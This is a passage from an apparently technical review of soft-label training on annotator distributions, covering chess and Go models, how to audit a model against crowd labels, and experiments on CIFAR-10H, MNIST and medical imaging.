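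The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity: players rated 1000 may resemble noisy players rated 1500, but players rated 1500 do not resemble noisy players rated 2000. They found that the entropy of the moves people chose in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. This fits their explanation but is not strong evidence for it, because the measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middle of the game, and because entropy is also high when a position offers several good moves. Two networks with quite different training data also reached about the same rating. Playing without a view of the board may therefore have limited them all, and the experiment does not separate this explanation from a lack of diversity.

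### Annotators who know different things

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by controlling what each simulated expert knew. They built a large collection of facts about fictional people and places, gave the experts different mixtures of true and false beliefs, and trained a language model on paragraphs the experts generated. When the experts' errors were independent, 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts were enough for the model to exceed 80% accuracy at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

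Shared misconceptions need another remedy. Abreu and colleagues drop the assumption that every expert is equally likely to label every input. Suppose half the questions in a dataset concern law and half cryptography. A lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other, so each scores 70% overall. If they share the labelling evenly in both fields, a random draw from their answers also scores 70%. But if each supplies 80% of the labels in their own field, it scores

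$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82.$$

The model now beats both experts without changing the temperature, which Proposition 1 rules out when experts are chosen uniformly. In the paper's experiments, experts who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts produced a nearly perfect model, as long as there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

This suggests that letting annotators skip examples they are unsure about would be a simple way to improve annotation projects. It works only if they recognise what they don't know. Someone who confidently believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania has no reason to skip a question about it.

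A model may also be able to answer a question that none of its sources could. Abreu and colleagues tested questions that required two facts, each known to a different expert. The model answered 34% of them correctly, while a simple guessing strategy got 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. A vote among the experts could not account for this, because none of them knew enough to answer correctly. However, the experiment used tidy, artificial facts, and many annotation tasks don't involve combining facts in this way.

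### Predicting people and playing well

Chess also shows that a stronger player can be less human-like. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict which move a person will play. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games by players within a single 100-point rating band. The best Maia network matched 52.9% of human moves in the band where it was most accurate. The best version of Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, matched 46.0%, and Stockfish matched 41.1%, although both engines at full strength play far better than people.

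Even a perfect model of the crowd could not predict every move, because players of equal strength often choose different moves. Its highest possible score is the share of players who choose the most popular move, averaged over positions. For the balloon pair, the equivalent figure is 65.9%.

Many engines get much of their strength from search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of search to Maia, its predictions of human moves became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Maia did not lack data either. Leela can go from random moves to a superhuman rating of about 3000 with the same number of games, because its games provide a different training target.

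Maia's results also fit the idea that a group's vote is slightly better than its typical member's choice. The networks were usually most accurate for players one rating band above those they were trained on. For example, the network trained on players rated 1100 to 1199 best predicted the moves of players rated 1200 to 1299. A group's most popular move may resemble the typical move of a slightly stronger group, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

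The vote does not remove every mistake. Maia nearly always predicted people's moves better than Leela did, even when those moves were blunders. If players blundered in unrelated ways, training on other people's games would hardly help Maia predict a particular blunder. Its advantage suggests that players of similar strength fall for some of the same traps, and that a network can recognise them from the position.

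Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Playing Dumb*. They studied Maia-2, a single network that predicts moves using the players' ratings as an input. They collected more than a million positions where its top choice for the weakest players is a blunder but its top choice for stronger players is the best move. To the extent that Maia-2 predicts weak players accurately, these errors are common to many of them, and lowering the temperature would make the blunders more frequent.

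A network that reproduces such errors may still contain the information needed to avoid them. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from Maia-2's internal activity. The classifiers' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating Maia-2 was imitating. When the researchers retrained only the network's last layer to choose the best move, accuracy on held-out positions in the lowest rating group rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

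This result suggests that a modest amount of training on correct labels might undo harm from soft-label training, but it may not transfer. Maia-2 had learned from players of all levels, so its knowledge could have come from the stronger ones. Jiao and colleagues also chose positions where the network already found the best move when imitating strong players. A model trained only on a weak crowd might have much less to recover.

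The importance of the training target is clearer when the network design stays the same, as in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). When trained on human games, the design matched 57.1% of human moves, a record for this task. It added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength when trained on games that an engine played against itself, and versions of Leela that used the design beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Leela also uses search when it plays, so the comparison does not isolate the target's effect on the network's top-ranked move.

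The best-known comparison comes from the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that human expert data may "impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to copy it. They trained one network to predict experts' moves and another with the same architecture by having it play against itself. The first predicted human moves more accurately, but the second, AlphaGo Zero, beat it within its first 24 hours of training.

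AlphaGo Zero learns from soft labels too. In each position, a search starts from the network's current move probabilities $p$ and produces a stronger set, $\pi$. Training then lowers

$$-\sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a,$$

where $a$ runs over the possible moves, together with terms for predicting the winner and keeping the parameters small. This is the cross-entropy used for annotator distributions, with the search in place of the crowd. As the network improves, the search improves with it and provides better labels. A fixed set of human labels has no such mechanism. The ceiling therefore comes from the source of the labels and not from their softness.

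Both Go players used search during their games, so the games did not test each network's most probable move alone. Search made a large difference for a later, larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its most probable move. The two networks also differed in both training data and targets. Even so, the weaker player had the network that better predicted people's moves.

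A model that starts by learning from people can still surpass them. The original AlphaGo first learned to predict expert moves, then trained through self-play with the goal of winning games "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy" (Silver, 2016). The later AlphaGo Master combined AlphaGo Zero's algorithm with human data and beat the strongest human professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero, trained without human data, won 89 of 100 games against Master. Both programs could learn from who won, which does not depend on human judgement. Most labelling tasks lack such a signal.

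### When similar examples correct one another

The ideal model learns a separate annotator distribution for every possible input. A real model must apply what it learns from one example to others, which can make it more accurate than the plurality label. Suppose three annotators label each example in a two-class task, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The plurality label is then right 64.8% of the time. If a model groups together 100 similar examples that share a correct class, it effectively learns from 300 votes. The majority of those votes will almost certainly be correct, so the model's top class can be right on nearly all the examples, including many whose own plurality label is wrong.

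A small simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows this. Five artificial experts sorted inputs into ten classes, each using its own distorted version of the correct rule. The researchers trained a simple linear model on 10,000 examples, each labeled by one randomly chosen expert. When the experts' distortions were large and the temperature was low, the model did better than the best expert. Each example's only label was also its plurality label, so the model must have beaten the plurality too. It could do this only by averaging out the experts' individual errors across examples.

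The same process can even remove a shared error, if the model cannot tell which examples will mislead people. In the earlier example, the average annotator scores 81.5%. If each item has only two possible answers, and the model can recognise the correct one but cannot distinguish the three kinds of item, it will learn to give the correct answer a probability of 0.815 on every item. Its top class will then always be right, even on items that 70% of annotators get wrong. A model that also learns to recognise the misleading items will match the crowd more closely, and its accuracy will fall to 90%.

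A more capable model can be at greater risk of reproducing human errors, because it may pick up subtler cues to when people go wrong, and soft-label training rewards it for using them. More examples with the same cues would only make the errors easier to learn. The chess results suggest that such cues are common, at least in a game where players of similar strength make similar mistakes in many positions.

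Training may also stop before the model fully matches the crowd's label distribution. Suppose a strong model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on a two-class item that only 30% of annotators label correctly. Its top class changes only when that probability falls below 0.5, two-thirds of the way to the crowd's 0.3. Brief soft-label training could therefore make the model noticeably less confident without changing its accuracy, which might fall only if training continued.

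## Finding out whether the model already outperforms the crowd

Soft-label training can make a model less accurate where most annotators share an error that the model avoids. How often that happens depends on the task, the annotators and the model, so anyone considering this training should first measure it against an independent reference.

### Sources of reference labels

The most convincing reference is an answer that anyone can check. A program can count the shapes in an image it has drawn, verify a sum or run a piece of code. Even these answers can be wrong. Kucharski cites CORE-Bench, an automatically graded benchmark on which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 exposed errors in grading rules that people had written. The model's score went up once the errors were found.

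Some judgements are predictions, which can be checked against what later happens. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) compared people's and algorithms' predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They repeated an earlier experiment in which laypeople had done as well as a statistical algorithm, and got nearly the same result. In three other datasets, however, the algorithms did better, especially when participants weren't told after each prediction whether they had been right. Annotators rarely get such feedback, so a human score obtained with it may overstate how accurate annotators are.

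Outcomes can also be missing in a way that favours the humans. If doctors take biopsies mainly where a radiologist has seen something suspicious, a model that detects a tumour the radiologist missed may get no credit for it.

Where no check or outcome exists, experts can adjudicate. They need a written convention for cases like the two sinking boats, or the audit will measure which convention each side follows. They also need an advantage over the annotators, such as more time or better evidence. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20% of prostate tumours are hardly visible or invisible on a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. A second radiologist with the same scan would probably miss them too, but a pathologist can find them in the removed tissue.

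### Counting the disagreements that matter

The audit uses a random sample of items like those the model will handle, none of which were in its training data. It has to score the model, the average annotator and the plurality label on the same items, because a difference in difficulty between two samples could easily exceed the model's lead.

For a system that will answer with its top class, the score to beat is the plurality label's. Let $b$ be the share of items on which the model is right and the plurality wrong, and $c$ the share on which the plurality is right and the model wrong. A perfect fit to the crowd replaces every answer of the model's with the plurality label, so

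$$\text{change in top-class accuracy} = c - b.$$

The table gives an example in which $b$ is 9% and $c$ is 4%.

| | Plurality right | Plurality wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 86% | 9% | 95% |
| Model wrong | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Total | 90% | 10% | 100% |

Fitting the crowd perfectly would lower this model's accuracy from 95% to 90%. The totals alone show this, but $b$ and $c$ also show what an imperfect fit could do. Accuracy would fall to 86% if the model learned all the crowd's errors and none of its corrections, and rise to 99% if it learned all the corrections and none of the errors.

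Items on which the model and the plurality agree do not affect $c - b$, so experts can skip them. In a sample of 1,000, they would have to judge only 130 to 140 items, depending on how often the model and the plurality give the same wrong answer on the ten items that both get wrong. The experts should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which is the model's.

The sample must still be large enough to rule out chance. The standard error of the difference is

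$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which for 1,000 items is 1.1 percentage points, small compared with a difference of five. With only 100 items it is 3.6 points. The audit would then rest on nine items against four, and 13 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

The number of annotators per item also matters. A vote of three people contains many individual errors, which a model can average out across similar examples, so counting them in $b$ would make the training look more harmful than it is. One remedy is to collect more labels for the items in $b$. If a larger crowd got 30 of those 90 items right and nothing else changed, $b$ would drop to 6% and the predicted loss would fall from five points to two.

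### Lower confidence with the same answer

On at least 86% of the items in this example, the model already chooses the soft label's top class. Training on such an item can lower the model's confidence but should not change its answer, because each step moves a class's score in proportion to $p_c - q_c$. The top class would have to tie with another class before the answer could switch. At a tie the two have equal $q$, so the step raises the top class's score relative to the other's, because the top class has the larger $p$.

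For the balloon pair, a model that starts at 0.98 for entailment would fall to 0.659 and still answer entailment. (In a real network, training on one example also affects others, so an answer may occasionally change.) The model's accuracy stays the same, but its cross-entropy against the hard label rises from 0.020 to 0.417. This matters if another part of the system uses the probabilities. For example, a company that sends every answer below 0.9 to a human reviewer would start paying for reviews of items the model already gets right.

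### When the crowd marks the test

If the only test labels are the plurality labels, a model's score is the rate at which it agrees with the vote. The model in the table would score 86% or 87%, although it is right 95% of the time. If it were then trained to fit the crowd perfectly, it would score 100% but be right only 90% of the time. The test would show a gain of at least 13 points when accuracy had fallen by five. Adding more items labeled in the same way would not fix this.

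Published benchmarks contain errors like this. Declerck and colleagues list several from SuperGLUE, including two where a model loses a point for answering sensibly. In the first, a passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the gold answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. The second asks what affects the motion of an object, and the gold labels mark "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect.

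Xu and colleagues worked out how much crowd labels alone can establish. They first find the highest accuracy the average annotator could have. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their rate of agreement is at least the rate at which both are right. If being right is positively correlated between annotators, that rate is at least the product of their accuracies. For annotators who agree with one another at rate $A$ and are all equally accurate, accuracy $a$ therefore satisfies

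$$a^2 \le A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \le \sqrt{A}.$$

On SNLI's test set this gives an upper limit of 87.9% for the average annotator. A more cautious version, which also holds when annotators differ in accuracy, gives 90.4%. Xu and colleagues treat a model's agreement with the aggregated label as a lower limit on its true accuracy. The language model SemBERT agreed with SNLI's gold labels 91.9% of the time, above both upper limits. Using the 87.9% limit, the researchers put their confidence that SemBERT beats the average annotator at 99.99%.

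ESIM, the strongest network in the 2017 experiment, scored 87.7%, which is too low for this method to show that it outperformed the average annotator. It may still have done so, because the method compares a low estimate of the model's performance with a high estimate of people's. Small test sets also make the result less certain. On a two-class sentiment task with 1,821 test items, the best model agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time, against an upper limit of 93.9% for people, but the confidence that it outperformed them was only 62%.

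The lower limit assumes that when the aggregated label is wrong, the model chooses the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. Soft-label training can break this assumption. Xu and colleagues found that it held on their images of coloured shapes, where the weaker shape detector was right in 57.9% of such cases and the stronger one in 89.5%. But those detectors had learned from computer-generated examples, not from the crowd's answers. A model fitted perfectly to the crowd repeats the plurality's mistake every time. In the earlier example, it would agree with the vote on 100% of items but be right on only 90%, so the lower limit would be ten points too high.

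The SNLI models had also learned from crowd workers' labels, so the 99.99% is less reliable than it looks. Even a valid certificate would show only that a model beats the average annotator, not the plurality label. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check their assumptions, and those labels would be enough to start counting $b$ and $c$.

### Published human baselines

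Reports that a model is "superhuman" are a poor substitute for this audit. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the word for models that exceed average human accuracy on a benchmark's questions, but such models might not beat a human vote. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) that the comparison depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains and which people the researchers sampled. Researchers often sample the people who are easiest to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers.

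Their remedy is a scale based on the world's population. A question's level is $-\log_B p$, where $p$ is the share of people who would answer it correctly. If the base $B$ is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Since nobody can test a representative sample of humanity on every question, they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that did take a test. This could make general claims about human-level AI easier to compare. But for a decision about soft labels, the relevant people are the annotators who will supply them, even if those annotators are far better or worse than the rest of humanity.

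A human baseline can also be measured on too few questions to support the comparison. On BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes-or-no question task, the human baseline of 89.0% comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, so its standard error is 3.1 points. The best of the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list scored 92.4%. That lead of 3.4 points is hardly more than one standard error, even before allowing for errors in the answer key.

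Pay and scoring rules also vary. Workers on one reading-comprehension task received $3.60 an hour, while those on several other SuperGLUE tasks received $23.75. For SQuAD1.1, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the researchers scored human performance by comparing one worker's answer with the other workers' answers. The best systems beat this baseline by 8.3 points on exact matches. Some of that gap may come from workers highlighting slightly different words for the same answer, which would count as a human error.

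Models may also have seen the test during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that many claims about outperforming people rest on public benchmarks whose questions and answers have been online for years. Declerck and colleagues cite a case in which a model's accuracy on WebQuestions, a question-answering dataset, fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. In an audit, memorised reference answers would inflate $b$, and someone could then reject soft labels to protect an ability the model doesn't have.

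In 2023, Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence established neither that language models were superhuman nor that people were still better. They asked benchmark creators to publish every annotator's answers, which would let anyone calculate the accuracy of both the average annotator and the most common answer. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, reports should give the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Reports should also justify a human summary figure that is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's. The same details are worth recording when auditing a model against its annotators.

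### Knee X-rays graded by doctors and by pain

A study of knee osteoarthritis, which slides from the National Academies summarise, shows how different a model can look when it is judged against an outcome instead of human labels. Radiologists grade the disease from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers had these grades for 4,172 American patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, along with the patients' own reports of how much each knee hurt. They trained a neural network to predict the patient's pain from the X-ray, rather than mainly to copy the radiologists' grades.

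The researchers used 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients to develop the network and kept the other 1,295 patients for testing. A smaller part of the training loss rewarded the network for predicting the radiologists' grade and 18 other features that radiologists look for. Human judgements therefore helped shape what the network learned, but pain remained the main target.

The researchers first converted the radiologists' grades into the pain scores that best matched them in the development data, so they could compare the grades fairly with the network's predictions. On the test patients, the grades explained 10% of the variation in pain and the predictions explained 16%. When the researchers used both together, the grades no longer added anything statistically significant.

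The researchers then sorted the network's predictions into five groups, each the same size as the corresponding group of radiologists' grades. This coarser version still explained 15% of the variation, but it matched the radiologist's grade only 49% of the time. A test that treated the radiologists' grades as correct would have made it look wrong about half the knees.

Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%. This may be partly because doctors developed the grading scale decades ago in white British populations. If so, the radiologists shared the same errors, and having more of them apply the scale would not have removed those errors.

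The network's predictions remained informative after the researchers controlled for race, income and education, and they beat the grades within each of these groups. This weakens the objection that the network recognised a patient's race or income from the X-ray and used that to guess their pain. A better objection is that the radiologists were not trying to predict pain. Their scale describes visible damage to the joint, and some people with badly damaged knees feel little pain. The study shows that X-rays contain information about pain that the grades leave out, not that the network is a better radiologist. It also doesn't compare the network with a second one trained only to copy the grades.

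Bhattacharya and colleagues did make that kind of comparison for prostate cancer. They trained four network designs on MRI scans from 75 patients who later had their prostates removed. They trained each design once on radiologists' outlines of tumours on the scans, and separately on labels that a pathologist or a pathology algorithm had made on the removed tissue. They aligned the tissue images with the scans so the networks could learn to find on a scan what only the tissue had revealed.

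The radiologists' outlines missed cancers that the tissue labels showed, and the tumours they did mark were only about three-quarters as large as in the tissue labels. Networks trained on the outlines also did worse than networks trained on the tissue labels, even though the researchers had already used the tissue to relabel any outlined area without cancer as benign. The networks learned the errors that remained, which were mostly omissions.

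The algorithm's tissue labels were the best for finding tumours in the patients who had surgery. Networks trained on these labels separated aggressive cancers from other tissue with a score of 0.91 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a second group of 275 men, who had biopsies instead of surgery, the score was 0.87 to 0.88.

Neither study used soft labels from a crowd, but both show the value of a reference that did not come from the human judges. Such references can be hard to get. According to the National Academies slides, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's reading, while X-rays paired with a record of the patient's pain are much rarer. But an audit needs far fewer reference items than training does. The knee network was trained on about 25,000 observations, whereas a thousand items would be enough to detect a five-point difference like the one in the table.

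## Effects measured in image classification

Many image datasets have a reference label that did not come from the annotators. The photographs in CIFAR-10 had categories before crowd workers labeled them, and the correct label for a handwritten digit is the one its writer intended. Researchers can therefore measure accuracy separately from human-likeness and check whether soft labels improve one at the expense of the other.

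### The crowd behind CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of the test photographs. Each of the 2,571 workers they recruited classified 200 photographs for $1.50. An obvious photograph appeared every 20 trials, and the researchers discarded the 14 workers who got fewer than 75% of these right. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes the dataset as poorly suited to research on label noise because such controls limit human error.

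Peterson and colleagues do not report the average worker's accuracy, but an upper limit follows from how often everyone agreed. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, report that the workers were unanimous on only 35.7% of the photographs. If 51 workers were each right 98% of the time on every photograph, independently of one another, they would all be right on

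$$0.98^{51} \approx 0.357$$

of them, which is the observed share. Real mistakes cluster on difficult photographs, and clustering leaves more photographs unanimous for the same average accuracy. The true average must therefore be below 98%.

The plurality label is even more accurate. *CROWDLAB* found that a simple majority vote is highly accurate with about 50 labels per photograph. Shared errors must therefore be rare in this dataset, and even a network that is much better than the average worker should lose little accuracy from soft labels. So CIFAR-10H is good for measuring the benefits of soft labels, but it is a weak test of the 2017 warning.

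### Networks trained from scratch

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on the soft labels, using 9,000 photographs at a time, and trained the same designs on the original hard labels for comparison. Soft labels existed only for CIFAR-10's test photographs, so the researchers tested the networks on its 50,000 training photographs. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% with hard labels to 84.5% with soft labels, and all eight designs improved.

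The gain was larger on photographs that looked less like the training data. The least similar test set came from ImageNet, a much bigger collection, with zebras labeled as horses and gazelles as deer. Accuracy on that set rose from 49.4% to 51.4%, and cross-entropy against the correct labels fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The networks' second choices also became more human-like. On held-out CIFAR-10H photographs, their two most likely classes matched people's about 5% more often.

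These networks were probably less accurate than the average worker. Peterson and colleagues found that most human uncertainty was in about 30% of the photographs. If workers were nearly always right on the rest, an average accuracy of only 84% would mean they were wrong more than half the time on that 30%, and a majority vote would then often fail. Lalor, Wu and Yu would therefore have predicted an improvement.

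However, collecting 51 judgements can correct a wrong label as well as add information about uncertainty. Either could raise accuracy, and the comparison with the original hard labels can't separate the two effects. *Same Target, Different Basins* avoids this problem by comparing soft labels with the majority vote of the same workers. It trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H photographs and tested it on the other 2,000, across ten random splits.

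The comparison also includes two ways of softening labels without using human disagreement. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the named class to all the others equally. Mixup trains the network on blends of two photographs, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Calibration error, in the last column, measures how far the network's confidence differs from its accuracy.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Cross-entropy to annotators | Entropy correlation | Calibration error |
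|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.73 | 0.29 | 7.0% |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 6.0% |
| Soft labels | 86.9% | 0.51 | 0.39 | 1.9% |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 9.8% |

Soft labels gained 1.2 percentage points over the majority vote, close to the one point that Peterson and colleagues found. The standard error of the 1.2-point gain is about 0.4 points if the runs are treated as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Label smoothing gained only 0.2 points, so softness alone does not explain the improvement. The particular classes that people confused seem to matter.

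A further control paired each photograph with the annotator distribution of another photograph chosen at random. Accuracy fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. This is unsurprising, because most photographs of cats were then labeled as something else. Swapping distributions only between photographs of the same class would have been more informative.

*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports a similar result. It converted the ten-class problem into ten yes-or-no problems, kept only the photographs on which no more than 90% of workers agreed, and varied the number of workers from 1 to 45. Adding workers reduced classification error, but by less when models were trained on majority votes than when they were trained on every worker's answer.

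When few workers label each photograph, how the network is trained on their answers may also matter. *Same Target, Different Basins* tested multipass, a method that trains on one worker's answer at a time and covers all of them over successive epochs. With ten answers per photograph, multipass reached a cross-entropy of 0.54 against the full annotator distribution, compared with 0.58 for soft labels. Multipass and two similar methods did better than soft labels at all four sample sizes, from 5 to 50 answers, though accuracy hardly differed.

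The size of this advantage is uncertain because each setting had only five runs. Soft labels scored worse with 50 answers (0.56) than with 25 (0.54), although more answers should have helped. With the full annotator distributions, the two training methods did not differ significantly, as expected given their shared objective.

### Fine-tuning networks that were already accurate

A second experiment by Peterson and colleagues came closer to the conditions described in the 2017 warning. They first trained the eight designs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 hard-labelled photographs, roughly matching or exceeding the designs' published accuracies. They then fine-tuned each network on 9,000 CIFAR-10H photographs for up to 150 epochs, using either hard or soft labels. The soft-label version had no hard labels to constrain it during fine-tuning. It also used 50 times as many soft-labelled examples as SLMG.

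PyramidNet was among the strongest of these networks. Fine-tuning on soft labels reduced its cross-entropy against the human labels from 0.54 to 0.28. The table compares the two kinds of fine-tuning for four of the designs, and lower values are better in every column. The last two columns use CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer photographs that resemble those in CIFAR-10.

| Network | Human labels: after hard | Human labels: after soft | Correct labels: after hard | Correct labels: after soft | CIFAR-10.1: after hard | CIFAR-10.1: after soft |
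|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| ResNet preact | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| PyramidNet | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Soft labels made all four networks much more human-like. They slightly raised cross-entropy against the correct labels on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs but lowered it on CIFAR-10.1. A change in confidence could explain both results. In the from-scratch experiment, Peterson and colleagues found that soft labels made networks far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

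Whether soft labels lower the average loss depends on how often the network is wrong. If they lower the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.95 where the network is right, and raise it from 0.05 to 0.10 where it is wrong, the loss rises by 0.041 on each right answer and falls by 0.693 on each wrong one. The reduction on one wrong answer offsets the increase on about 17 right ones, so the average loss falls only if the network is wrong on more than about 6% of photographs. An accurate network's error rate may be below that threshold on familiar photographs and above it on harder ones.

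Peterson and colleagues report "no loss in accuracy" with human labels but omit the figures, and the cross-entropy values in the table can't show whether accuracy fell. When a network is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability below one half, so its loss on that photograph is at least 0.69. PyramidNet's average loss of 0.13 therefore shows only that it was wrong on at most about a fifth of photographs. A drop in accuracy of half a percentage point would be consistent with that limit, though the researchers would presumably have mentioned a large drop.

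It is also unclear how many of these networks started out more accurate than the average worker. Two smaller networks that Singh and Pakrashi trained on the same 50,000 photographs scored 93.0% and 95.1% on the test set, a few points below 98%, the upper limit for the average worker. The strongest designs in the earlier experiment may have matched or beaten the average worker. But they had little room to beat the plurality label, so the absence of a visible loss is weak evidence about tasks with many shared errors.

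The benefit on new photographs may not require a separate soft label for every image. Peterson and colleagues also averaged the human labels within each class and used the ten averages as training targets, so every photograph of a cat had the same soft label. PyramidNet's cross-entropy against the human labels was 0.36 with these averages, worse than the 0.28 with individual soft labels. On CIFAR-10.1, however, the class averages did better than individual soft labels for PyramidNet and ResNet preact, and worse for the other two networks in the table. Individual labels help a network match people, but much of the gain against correct labels may come from learning which classes people tend to confuse.

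Soft labels also changed how the networks responded to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to mislead a classifier. Under a simple attack, soft-label fine-tuning improved accuracy for five of the eight networks. ResNet preact improved most, from 17% to 29%. PyramidNet fell from 22% to 19%, ResNeXt lost one percentage point, and Shake-Shake stayed at 39%. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft ones, although the loss rose more slowly for the soft-label networks. Soft labels alone are therefore not a reliable defense against deliberate attacks.

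### Digits with competing labels

Annotating a dataset again can more carefully separate the effects of corrected labels from those of softer labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, re-annotated two sets of digits, one from MNIST and one from Ambiguous-MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits whose labels come from the writing process itself. Ambiguous-MNIST consists of images made by a neural network that blends two digits, and its labels are probabilities from an existing classifier.

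The researchers deliberately included many difficult images. They asked 480 people to answer yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits, and about six people labeled each image. In the main version of their soft labels, "unsure" counts half as much as "yes". Someone who answers yes to 7 and unsure to 1 therefore contributes two-thirds of a vote to 7 and one-third to 1.

The annotators' majority label differed from the old label on about 3% of the handwritten digits, but on about 33% of the synthetic ones. Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks on the old labels, the new majority labels and the human soft labels. The table shows how many percentage points each change of labels added to accuracy, scored against the new majority label. An image is "disputed" if its annotators disagreed.

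| Digits | Network | Old to new majority: unanimous | Old to new majority: disputed | New majority to soft: unanimous | New majority to soft: disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | One hidden layer | +0.6 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Handwritten | Two hidden layers | −0.9 | −0.4 | +1.9 | +4.9 |
| Handwritten | LeNet | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Synthetic | One hidden layer | +14.0 | +1.3 | +6.0 | +4.6 |
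| Synthetic | Two hidden layers | +9.0 | +0.7 | +7.1 | +6.3 |
| Synthetic | LeNet | +14.8 | +4.4 | +4.0 | +4.4 |

On handwritten digits, new majority labels made little difference, and most of the gain came from using soft labels. On synthetic digits, the new majority labels helped a great deal where people were unanimous, and soft labels added another 4 to 7 points. The two effects are harder to separate for the synthetic set because its old labels were already soft, so switching to the new majority labels changed both the source of the labels and their softness.

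Human-likeness improved more consistently than accuracy. For LeNet, the strongest of the three networks, the KL divergence from the human labels (lower is more human-like) on disputed handwritten digits was 2.21 after training on the old labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. On unanimous digits it was about 0.18 with all three. With soft labels, the networks' confidence also varied less between training runs. The researchers saw the same effect on CIFAR-S, a set of photographs for which people had given probabilities for their one or two most likely classes.

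The human majority labels in this test came from the same people as the soft labels, so part of the accuracy gain could be better agreement with the crowd. The handwritten digits allow an independent check because their old labels record which digit the writer meant. On disputed digits, networks trained on soft labels matched the old labels more often than networks trained on the old labels themselves. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 58.9% for the simplest network, from 57.9% to 60.2% for the next and from 72.5% to 73.7% for LeNet. The test set has only about 180 disputed digits, so a gain of two points amounts to about four images.

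In this check, two of the three networks became less accurate when the majority's labels replaced the writer's, with LeNet dropping from 72.5% to 69.8%. Shared errors could explain this, since a majority sometimes reads a writer's 7 as a 1. But only a small share of labels had changed, and five images would account for LeNet's entire drop.

None of these networks was better than the crowd. On the handwritten test digits where the annotators were unanimous, their answers always matched the original labels, while the networks got between 84% and 95% right. If all the changed labels were on disputed digits, the human majority was right on about 92% of those, against 56% to 75% for the networks. The researchers used small networks and trained them on only about 2,100 digits. The results support the claim that soft labels can improve a weak model, but the researchers did not test a strong one.

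On the synthetic digits, scoring against different labels can reverse the conclusion. The next table gives accuracy on the disputed digits, measured first against the machine-made labels and then against the human majority.

| Network | Trained on | Machine-made labels | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Machine-made labels | 77.1% | 53.9% |
| One hidden layer | Human soft labels | 50.8% | 59.8% |
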